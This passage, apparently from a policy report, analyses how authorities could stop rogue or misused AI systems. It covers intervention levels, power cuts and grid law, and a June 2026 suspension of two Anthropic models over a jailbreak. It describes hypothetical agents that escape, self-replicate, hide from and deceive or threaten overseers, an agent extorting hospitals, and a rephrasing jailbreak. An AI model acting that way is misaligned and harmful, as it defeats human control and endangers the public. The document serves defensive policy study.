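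It is hard to confirm that the system has stopped, because when suspicious traffic ends, the agent may have shut down, moved or become dormant. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats removing the threat as a separate stage after containment. If engineers restore the network while a dormant copy survives, the danger will be roughly what it was before the shutdown. The order should therefore specify what evidence would count as success and who must be satisfied before anyone switches the machines back on.

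### Six places to intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues describe "intervention levels" that range from the hardware and buildings an AI system needs to the software and communications that let it act. Different people have technical control at each level. The table lists six levels at which a stop is possible.

| Level | Who controls it | A narrow stop | A broad stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
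| User access | The developer, or a company reselling access | Suspend one account | Cut off all customers | The user or agent has other accounts |
| Model service | The developer or its cloud provider | Withdraw one model | Stop all inference | Copies run on other people's machines |
| Network | Internet providers, exchanges and data-centre operators | Block one internet address | Disconnect many networks | One missed route stays open |
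| Data centre | The building's operator | Switch off one customer's machines | Close the building | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| Chips | Their owner, or perhaps a future licensing body | Disable one chip | Disable every chip of a given type | The chips have no remote off switch |
| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Disconnect one building | Black out a district | Backup power takes over |

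A stop is usually less precise the further it is from the model, because the people in control know less about what is running. A developer can see what each account asks its model to do. An internet provider sees mostly encrypted traffic, and an electric utility sees only how much power a building draws. The utility can't cut off a rogue agent without also cutting off whatever else is in the building, which might include a bank's payment system.

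The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the criminal's internet address or access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, and companies that may never have dealt with one another would have to coordinate.

The chip-based option is the least developed of the six. Mark Nitzberg, a Berkeley researcher, suggested to Hall that manufacturers could build a keep-alive signal into every data-centre chip. The chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Its great advantage is that nobody would need to find the chip or telephone its owner. But anyone able to block the signal, or an ordinary network fault, could shut down every data centre that depended on it. Replacing the chips already in use would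 also take years.

### Cutting the power

People who ask why nobody would just pull the plug on an AI system usually mean cutting off its electricity. In an October 2026 white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues explain why US authorities could not do this both quickly and lawfully.

The white paper describes six escalating responses, starting with monitoring. The next is voluntary disconnection from the network and cancelling the agent's passwords, followed by shutting down the model and then the data centre. After that, the government could compel internet companies to cut the connection. Disconnecting the building from the electricity grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

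A government would need to cut the power only if everything else had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has turned the developer's own monitoring and passwords against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable system could try to bring about all four by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so the chance of them occurring together can't be estimated as if they were independent.

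The legal obstacle is that nobody wrote electricity law with shutting down an AI in mind. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for activity inside a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Utilities can normally cut off a customer who doesn't pay or whose equipment threatens the grid, but a data centre hosting a rogue agent may pay on time and have sound equipment. The authorities could eventually get a court order, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

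Emergency powers over the grid exist mainly to prevent blackouts. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports on an October order that allowed large electricity customers to be moved onto backup power if necessary. Moving a data centre onto backup power would relieve the grid, but it would not stop a rogue agent running there.

Colgan and colleagues think an order to cut electricity could fail in five ways, including backup power, failure to find the agent's machines, and legal and institutional uncertainty about who may do what. The agent might also have access to computers outside the United States, where an American order would have no direct force.

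The white paper points to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Two episodes on the grid that serves Virginia fit this description. In 2024, data centres in Fairfax County switched to their generators all at once, and Quartz (2026) reports that the grid operator and the local utility had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts. In 2026, data centres dropped 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that policy must now address how data centres behave as well as what they cost.

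These episodes show a second problem with cutting the power. A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance, so a sudden loss of demand can destabilise it. An official who disconnected a whole cluster of data centres without warning the grid operator might black out nearby homes while the computers kept running on diesel generators. To stop the computers, somebody would also have to shut off the generators or wait for the fuel to run out.

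*An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes a very large AI data centre with neither generators nor backup batteries. Its engineers expect the local grid to be available 99.99 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year. A utility with the right to cut the building's power could stop it immediately. A company could more easily go without backup power for training, which can resume from saved weights, than for a service that customers need at every moment.

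### When pulling the plug would help

In a catastrophe that threatened the whole country, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore focus on a scenario in which a moderately dangerous system runs on machines the authorities can identify.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a data centre shared by many companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new passwords for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gives it no control over the firm's version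 or the machines.

Cutting the power could work here because the agent is in one building and is assumed to be unable to set itself up elsewhere quickly. But it would be far better for the data centre's operator to switch off only the firm's machines, leaving other tenants unaffected. If the operator refused, a court could order it to comply. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard the courts as the realistic route, and disconnection from the grid as at best a weak backstop. They also acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, in which case cutting the power would probably fail.

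The example also exposes a gap in the *AI Kill Switch Act*. A mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to fall under the bill, while the developer, which might be covered, couldn't carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. That is true of most of them, though the failed British amendment did address how.

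### Four kinds of target

A hosted model, which runs only on servers that its developer owns or rents, is the easiest to stop. The developer knows where the model is and can end inference for everyone within minutes. The main dangers are that the company refuses or that the order comes too late. Programs that the model's agents have left on other computers may keep running, so somebody still has to search for them.

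If thieves have the weights, shutting down the developer's service does not affect their copy. Investigators have to find the machines running it, and if the thieves are renting those machines, the cloud provider can switch them off. If a foreign government has taken the weights and runs them in its own data centres, American or European officials may have nobody to send an order to. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security of model weights. That is probably the best protection, since most ways to stop a stolen model depend on luck.

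With an open-weight model, copies are spread among thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. The developer can remove the file from its website, but that only prevents new downloads from that site. Officials can still pursue a particular criminal, or ask the large cloud providers to stop running the model. If the providers agree, that could greatly limit the use of a model too large for an ordinary computer, because few people own the hardware it needs. But anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running it, so an order might stop most use of the model without stopping the most dangerous user.

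An agent copied across many machines may be much easier or much harder to stop than it looks, depending on where its model runs. If its software is on a thousand computers but each copy has to send its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can disable all thousand by closing their accounts, even if nobody knows where the computers are. If the copies have the weights and enough computing power of their own, there is no single place to shut them all off. Investigators should therefore find out early whether the copies still depend on a hosted model.

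Speed matters most in stopping an agent that can run its own copies. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on machines that people can identify and hasn't yet built up copies elsewhere. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts an exercise in which the participants missed that window. They unplugged all the servers internationally, but it took them a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The outcome of this game reflects its players' assumptions about what such an AI could do, but a few months would be quick for an international agreement.

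### Stopping a system that has spread worldwide

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme options that the United States might use, quickly and alone, against a rogue AI. In this scenario, the AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion can damage electronics on the ground, but only across about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land about 150. Even then, the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold. The pulses would probably do more damage to the electricity grid, which people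 would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

The government could also try to shut down the internet, which was designed to keep working when parts of it fail. Taking over the systems that route traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier to disable, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the address records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

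Physically disconnecting everything would be impossible in the time available. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables could disrupt most internet traffic, but private cables and satellites would still carry some. These measures would also make it harder for people to coordinate their response, and none would remove the AI from the machines it was already running on.

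The remaining option is to use AI against AI. One type of program would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs, while another would hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more promising, but highly speculative. A tightly controlled hunter might lose to an opponent without such limits, and one with fewer controls could become a second rogue AI. The hunter would have one advantage, since it could use whole data centres openly while its opponent had to steal computing power.

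Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries need to plan together beforehand, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore vital. This supports the case for not building the most dangerous capabilities, although the paper doesn't compare that approach with other kinds of prevention, such as better safety research. Vermeer considers only the most extreme emergencies and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so the paper is not evidence that all shutdowns fail.

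### When the stop does more harm than the system

Broad shutdowns can themselves do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a loss of control into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down networks or whole regions of cloud computing. Class 2 measures shut down essential infrastructure in an emergency, including electricity, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

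Few incidents would fall between Class 0 and Class 1. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three. A graduated response may therefore have a large gap in the middle, where the next measure is many times more disruptive than the last.

As a rough guide, Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures only when the incident would do about as much damage as the measures themselves. That is too permissive if officials are unsure whether the danger is real or whether the remedy would work. If each has a 50 percent chance, the decision rule requires the threatened loss to be more than four times the harm from stopping. Almost nothing except a threat to humanity's survival would then justify a Class 2 shutdown.

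The paper also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to follow, somewhat as trading programs can in a market crash. An automatic circuit breaker suits this case because it interrupts the systems briefly and is easy to reset. If an AI is working against the people trying to stop it, a quick reset could be disastrous, so they should keep each measure in place until they have verified that it worked. Officials may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher admits that the paper doesn't explain how to tell them apart.

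### The value of a partial stop

A partial stop can still be useful. If an agent is trying stolen passwords from 100 machines and officials disconnect 90 of them, the attack slows by about nine-tenths. That could give hospitals time to change their passwords and software companies time to repair the flaws the agent is using. A slow stop can also help when harm builds up over weeks, because people still have time to limit it.

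Partial stops are worth much less against an agent that copies itself quickly. If the number of copies doubles every day, removing 90 percent of them sets the agent back only a little over three days, and officials would have to use that time to cut off its access to new machines. *Can't we just unplug it?*, another forum post, suggests that faster shutdown mechanisms may be only "a minor palliative" if AI systems gain power suddenly. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it seems too pessimistic about stopping the criminals and clumsy agents that officials are more likely to face first.

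Preparation can make a stop both more likely to work and less harmful. In the earlier example, a stop with an even chance of working was worth ordering if the chance of disaster was above 2 percent. If regular drills raised the chance that a stop works to 80 percent, because people had corrected the telephone numbers and practised disconnecting the machines, that threshold would fall to 1.25 percent. If hospitals and banks also had backups that halved the harm from a stop, it would fall to about 0.6 percent, and an official could act on much weaker evidence.

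Gruetzemacher similarly argues, on a larger scale, that leaders who know food, medicine and electricity would hold out are more likely to authorise a drastic stop when they need one. Gruetzemacher adds that this might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. That claim is more speculative because it assumes the AI would weigh its chances roughly as people do. The practical benefits don't depend on that assumption, because the same stores and spare equipment would help in a flood or an ordinary cyberattack.

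A backup works only if it doesn't fail along with the original. A hospital that switches from one model to another on the same cloud service will lose both if officials shut down the data centre. A second supplier would help, and so would a scheduling system that needs no AI, as long as staff still know how to use it. The hospital should test its backup by turning the AI off for a few hours on a quiet day. Many will be reluctant because the test costs money and might go wrong, but finding a fault this way is much less dangerous than finding it during an emergency.

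## Misuse, hesitation and the June 2026 suspension of two AI models

The US government's order of June 12, 2026 worked well as a shutdown. The Commerce Department knew which models it wanted to restrict and whom to write to, and both models were offline the same evening. But the department did not publish the order or its evidence, and it lifted the controls 18 days later. If its fears were exaggerated, the department misused a drastic power against a company the administration was already fighting, but if they were justified, it acted in time. Safeguards have to allow for both possibilities, because a rule that makes an emergency stop harder to misuse can also give a hesitant official an excuse to do nothing.

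### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it, setting off a 24-hour scramble. On Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners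 living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The company's other models stayed online.

Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

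### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. In his account, Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

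Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much less alarming problem. It said that the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Fable had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities and, in one case, had also written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including some of its own older and smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration.

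Anthropic showed the Amazon research to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert. According to Elly Rostoum's article for CEPA, a think tank, the researchers asked Fable to review code containing planted flaws and it refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. Moussouris concluded that the export controls themselves harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders find and repair such flaws every day.

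The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. The best support is Anthropic's statement that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But this account of the researchers' view is secondhand, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

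If other public models could do the same things, the order had almost no chance of preventing harm, because an attacker could use one of them instead. The best argument for the order is that nobody yet knew what else the technique could unlock. Fable's safeguards were restricting unusually strong hacking abilities, and a technique that had unlocked a minor one might have unlocked a dangerous one within days. That could justify a halt of a few days while experts tested the technique, but the argument gets weaker with each day of testing that finds nothing worse.

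Sacks may also be right that Anthropic refused to cooperate. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. According to CEPA, Anthropic says nobody genuinely asked for its cooperation. Whether a refusal would be alarming or reasonable depends on how serious the flaw was, so settling this dispute also requires evidence the government did not share.

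### Suspicion of revenge

Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label previously applied to foreign adversaries. Rasser reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

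In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's measures were unlawful, writing that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which isn't how people treat a company they suspect of sabotage. Fortune (2026) reported that a narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

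None of this proves that the Commerce Department acted out of revenge. It is a different department, it used a different law, and Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, over similar concerns, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking in general. But OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, and without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak or the feud explains the difference. That alone should make an honest official want to publish the reasons.

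### Export law and the lawsuit

The government did not publicly state its legal basis. It probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The department can impose a licence requirement at once through a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly.

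It is unclear whether someone who types a question into an AI model on an American server is receiving an export. Rozenshtein considers three things the department might have meant to control:

- The weights fit export law best, because they are a technology that somebody could take abroad. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the flaw.
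- Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. This would justify banning all foreign users only if the model's safeguards could not stop such answers.
- Remote use of the model is what the order seems to have covered, and here the law is weakest. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, presumably because its members doubted that existing law went so far.

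Rozenshtein still found the legal theory plausible, but Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, disputed it and sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion, some of whose developers were Canadians working from Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order went beyond what was allowed by both the export law and the main law on economic emergencies, which exempts informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great national importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February.

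No court decided whether Legion was right, because the company dropped its suit once access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). American courts can sometimes rule on a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always too short to litigate, but someone has to keep paying for the case. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a ruling, chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find negotiation faster. That is probably good advice for a company, but if every company follows it, the law will be no clearer and the next Commerce Secretary can send the same letter.

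### The terms of release

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. This slightly inconveniences many users to fix a flaw that may not have mattered.

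Besides fixing the jailbreak, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

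Several of these promises are sensible, and Anthropic says they build on work it was already doing. The way the government obtained them is more worrying. Officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once their concerns were met, but never said publicly what that required. An official who can switch off a product without giving reasons can ask for almost anything in return for switching it back on. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licences. After June 12, every developer knew that a company that declined the review might have its products restricted.

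### Who paid for the suspension

The timing limited the harm. Fable had been public for only three days, so few hospitals or banks could have come to depend on it, and its users could go back to the models they had used the week before. The same order would have done far more damage a year after release.

Still, some people lost a lot. Legion told the court that losing Fable threatened its survival. Security teams lost a tool for repairing their own software, while criminals could use foreign models with fewer safeguards. Companies abroad learned that an American official could remove a product overnight for reasons they would never see. Rasser expects such surprises to push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and not far behind. HSF Kramer advised businesses to prepare for suddenly losing their AI tools, and noted that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect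 information on users' nationality. That information might allow a future order to cut off only foreigners, which would be better for Americans but would also make such an order politically easier to give.

### Five theories of emergency power

People have argued for centuries about whether a government can break its usual rules in an emergency and still be bound by them once it ends. Five theories lead to quite different verdicts on the June order.

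Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no law can list every emergency beforehand, so somebody has to decide when one exists, and whoever does so holds the real power. On this view, the export law mattered less than the fact that Lutnick declared an emergency and a company worth nearly a trillion dollars obeyed within hours. That describes that Friday evening rather well, but it fits the following months less well, because Legion could sue, a judge ruled against another department, and Congress can still take the power away. Schmitt's point about lists is still a serious problem for anyone drafting a trigger, because the most dangerous incident may be one that nobody thought to include.

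The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) that democracies sometimes need to concentrate power temporarily. His model was the Roman dictator, whom a consul appointed, usually at the Senate's request, for no more than six months. Rossiter also studied how emergency decrees helped to destroy German democracy before 1933, and drew up conditions for avoiding this. Two of them were that the person who uses the power should not decide when the emergency begins or ends, and that the arrangement should provide for its own termination from the start. The June order met neither condition, because Lutnick started it, set no expiry date and chose when to lift it.

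In 2003 the law professor Oren Gross suggested that officials facing a grave threat may sometimes have to break the law, but should then admit it openly and let the public decide whether to approve or punish them. Since they can't be sure of approval, they will think hard before acting. Lutnick did nearly the opposite, claiming ordinary legal authority in a letter the public could not read. To satisfy Gross, he could have said that export law might not cover the case, shown his evidence and asked Congress to judge him. One danger of Gross's approach is that a popular government may win approval for treating an unpopular company lawlessly.

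In *The Emergency Constitution*, written about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, Ackerman (2004) argued that a frightened democracy was less likely to be too weak at first than "too strong in the long run". He proposed that the president be able to act alone only until Congress has time to vote, perhaps a week or two. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months, but further extensions would need 60 percent, then 70, then 80. The June order lasted 18 days, so it would probably have needed one vote under these rules. The president's party controlled Congress and might have approved the order without much thought, but the government would have had to show members some evidence. The later votes matter more, because no party could win them alone.

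Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that Ackerman's safeguards depend on the same politicians whose abuses they are meant to prevent. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted talk of setting constitutional rules aside in emergencies. Ackerman also acknowledged the practical worry that once an emergency power exists, officials will start using it for moderate crises. A jailbreak that makes a model repair code could well be such a crisis.

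*Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) defends relaxing constitutional rules in an emergency and argues that judges should almost always defer to the executive, because it has better information and can act faster. Posner and Vermeule would probably have left the June order in place. In their favour, the restrictions ended quickly, whereas critics of emergency powers often fear that such measures will become permanent. But their argument assumes that the executive knows more than the court and is trying to protect the public. In June the department seems to have relied heavily on one company's report about a competitor, and the Pentagon was openly quarrelling with the target. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, offers a better rule for such cases: judges should stop deferring and examine the facts themselves when there is reason to think officials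 have invented or grossly exaggerated an emergency. Lin did much the same when she compared the Pentagon's words with its conduct.

### When the holder does nothing

Focusing on the abuse of emergency powers can obscure the danger of not using them. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the MAX, but instead it reminded pilots how to respond and let Boeing work on a fix. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day. The FAA said it still saw no basis for doing so, then grounded it two days after China did.

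The FAA already had the legal power, trained staff and its own analysts' estimate of how many crashes to expect without a fix. An official with a new power over AI would have less information to act on and at least as many reasons to hesitate.

One reason officials may hesitate is the fear of blame, which also affects company managers. The victims of a false alarm are easy to find, and some hire lawyers, as Legion did. If officials wait and disaster follows, they can usually argue plausibly that the evidence was unclear. Public opinion may weaken this bias towards waiting. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, so a politician might gain votes by stopping a model. But voters who favour caution in a poll may react differently when their own software stops working.

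Economic dependence on AI grows with time. Rozenshtein observed that the government itself wanted a quick settlement in June, because a long ban on a leading model could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Once pension funds own shares in the company and hospitals depend on its models, the Treasury may become the strongest opponent of an emergency stop.

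When evidence is disputed, everyone can justify waiting. A developer can nearly always find a competent expert who reads the logs differently, and the official may have nobody able to judge who is right. Fortune reported that at a hearing in July, government lawyers defending the Pentagon described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them. The lawyers used that ignorance to justify acting against a company, but officials could just as easily use it to justify leaving one alone.

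A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. AI regulators also depend on developers for access to models and for people who understand them. Freese (2026) argues in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns* that a brake controlled by the person accelerating "is not much of a brake". Giving control to a government office doesn't solve this if its officials believe whatever the developer tells them. Rasser adds that capture can cause a false alarm, since in June a competitor's private report set off the shutdown and no independent body checked the report.

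Officials may also hesitate because they aren't sure what the law allows. One of Congressman Ted Lieu's arguments for the *AI Kill Switch Act* was that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). If the statute is unclear, a careful official might spend the first night of an emergency consulting lawyers, but the uncertainty wouldn't stop a reckless one from sending the letter.

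### Rasser's proposal

Klaassen and Frazier ask who pulls the trigger on a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. In June, the Commerce Secretary ordered two entire models shut off, and the Secretary's own judgment was the standard for when this was justified. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide real standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Amodei had similarly supported a government power to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

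Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, has the most detailed answer. He proposes that Congress create an independent agency, built around CAISI, to evaluate the security of frontier models. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency could begin a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order to reduce the danger. Independent experts would then check the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

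Three days seems very short for judging a model that its developer has tested for months. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results from its earlier review. This is convincing for a case like June's, because somebody could have typed the same requests into several other models and learned within hours whether Fable was unusual. A report that a model was hiding its intentions from its monitors would be much harder to check.

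Three days may also be too long if an agent is copying itself to new machines. The proposal would be stronger if it allowed an immediate stop of a day or two for spreading dangers, with the 72-hour review starting at the same time.

### Six safeguards

The first safeguard is to separate the body that finds the danger from the one that acts on it. Rasser treats these as two problems, because a government without emergency powers has to respond to an evaluator's findings with unsuitable laws, and one without a credible evaluator issues orders based on rumour. If a minister gives the order and an independent agency has to confirm the danger, neither can easily use the power alone to settle a grudge. This also discourages hesitation, since a minister who ignored a formal warning would struggle to claim ignorance later. The safeguard would fail if the minister could dismiss the evaluators. The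 Commerce Secretary can currently dismiss CAISI's director at will, so Rasser proposes fixed, staggered terms and protected funding.

An official who has to write findings must make a claim that other people can test. If Lutnick had written in his letter that Fable could do something no other public model could, Anthropic might have disproved it over the weekend, or discovered that it was true. The agency could keep the details of a jailbreak secret and publish the rest. A written record also protects a cautious official, because it shows what was known at the time. A record is worth requiring for decisions not to act as well, because an official who had to sign a page explaining why a warning did not justify a stop would read the warning more carefully.

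An expiry date matters because leaders rarely feel ready to give up a power. President de Gaulle took emergency powers in 1961 during an attempted military revolt in Algeria and, as Ackerman notes, kept them for months after it failed. But Rasser's 30-day deadline would not have shortened the June suspension, which ended well before then. A deadline can also put a dangerous model back in use because an overworked agency was late with its report. A short extension by a judge would be safer than an automatic restart, as long as each extension was harder to get than the last, as in Ackerman's scheme.

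Court review can be quick. In March Anthropic won a temporary order against the Pentagon in the same month it sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Even that would have been too slow to make much difference in June. A small panel of judges with security clearances could hear a challenge within days, and customers should be able to bring one, since a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue. Judges are also reluctant to overrule a government during a crisis. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision that almost every constitutional lawyer came to condemn. So courts are better at exposing bad faith afterwards than at preventing a mistake on the first night. Later review is still useful if officials know that a court will eventually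 see their evidence.

If shutting down a model protects the whole country, it seems unfair for a small company in San Jose to pay for it. Ackerman wanted the government to compensate innocent people it had detained. The same principle could cover customers' direct losses from an AI shutdown, though probably not the developer's if its own carelessness caused the danger. But an official may hesitate to sign an order that leads to large compensation claims. Paying claims from general taxation instead of the agency's budget would reduce this problem. The scheme should also pay less to businesses that made no effort to keep a backup, because full compensation would give them less reason to keep one.

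A graduated response would probably have changed the most in June. Rasser proposes matching the measure to the finding:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on its use, narrower access and fuller records |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
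| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

If Anthropic was right, Fable belonged in the first row and needed a repair that customers might hardly have noticed. If Sacks was right, it belonged in the third or fourth row. The two sides would still have disagreed, but about a question testers could help answer. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. These criteria are sensible, but an outside evaluator should do the scoring because Anthropic and Amazon are among the companies drafting the scale.

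Milder measures also give a nervous official an option short of shutting everything down. But the official may choose one just to appear to be acting when only a shutdown would work. The FAA's reminder to pilots after the first 737 MAX crash was a milder measure of this kind.

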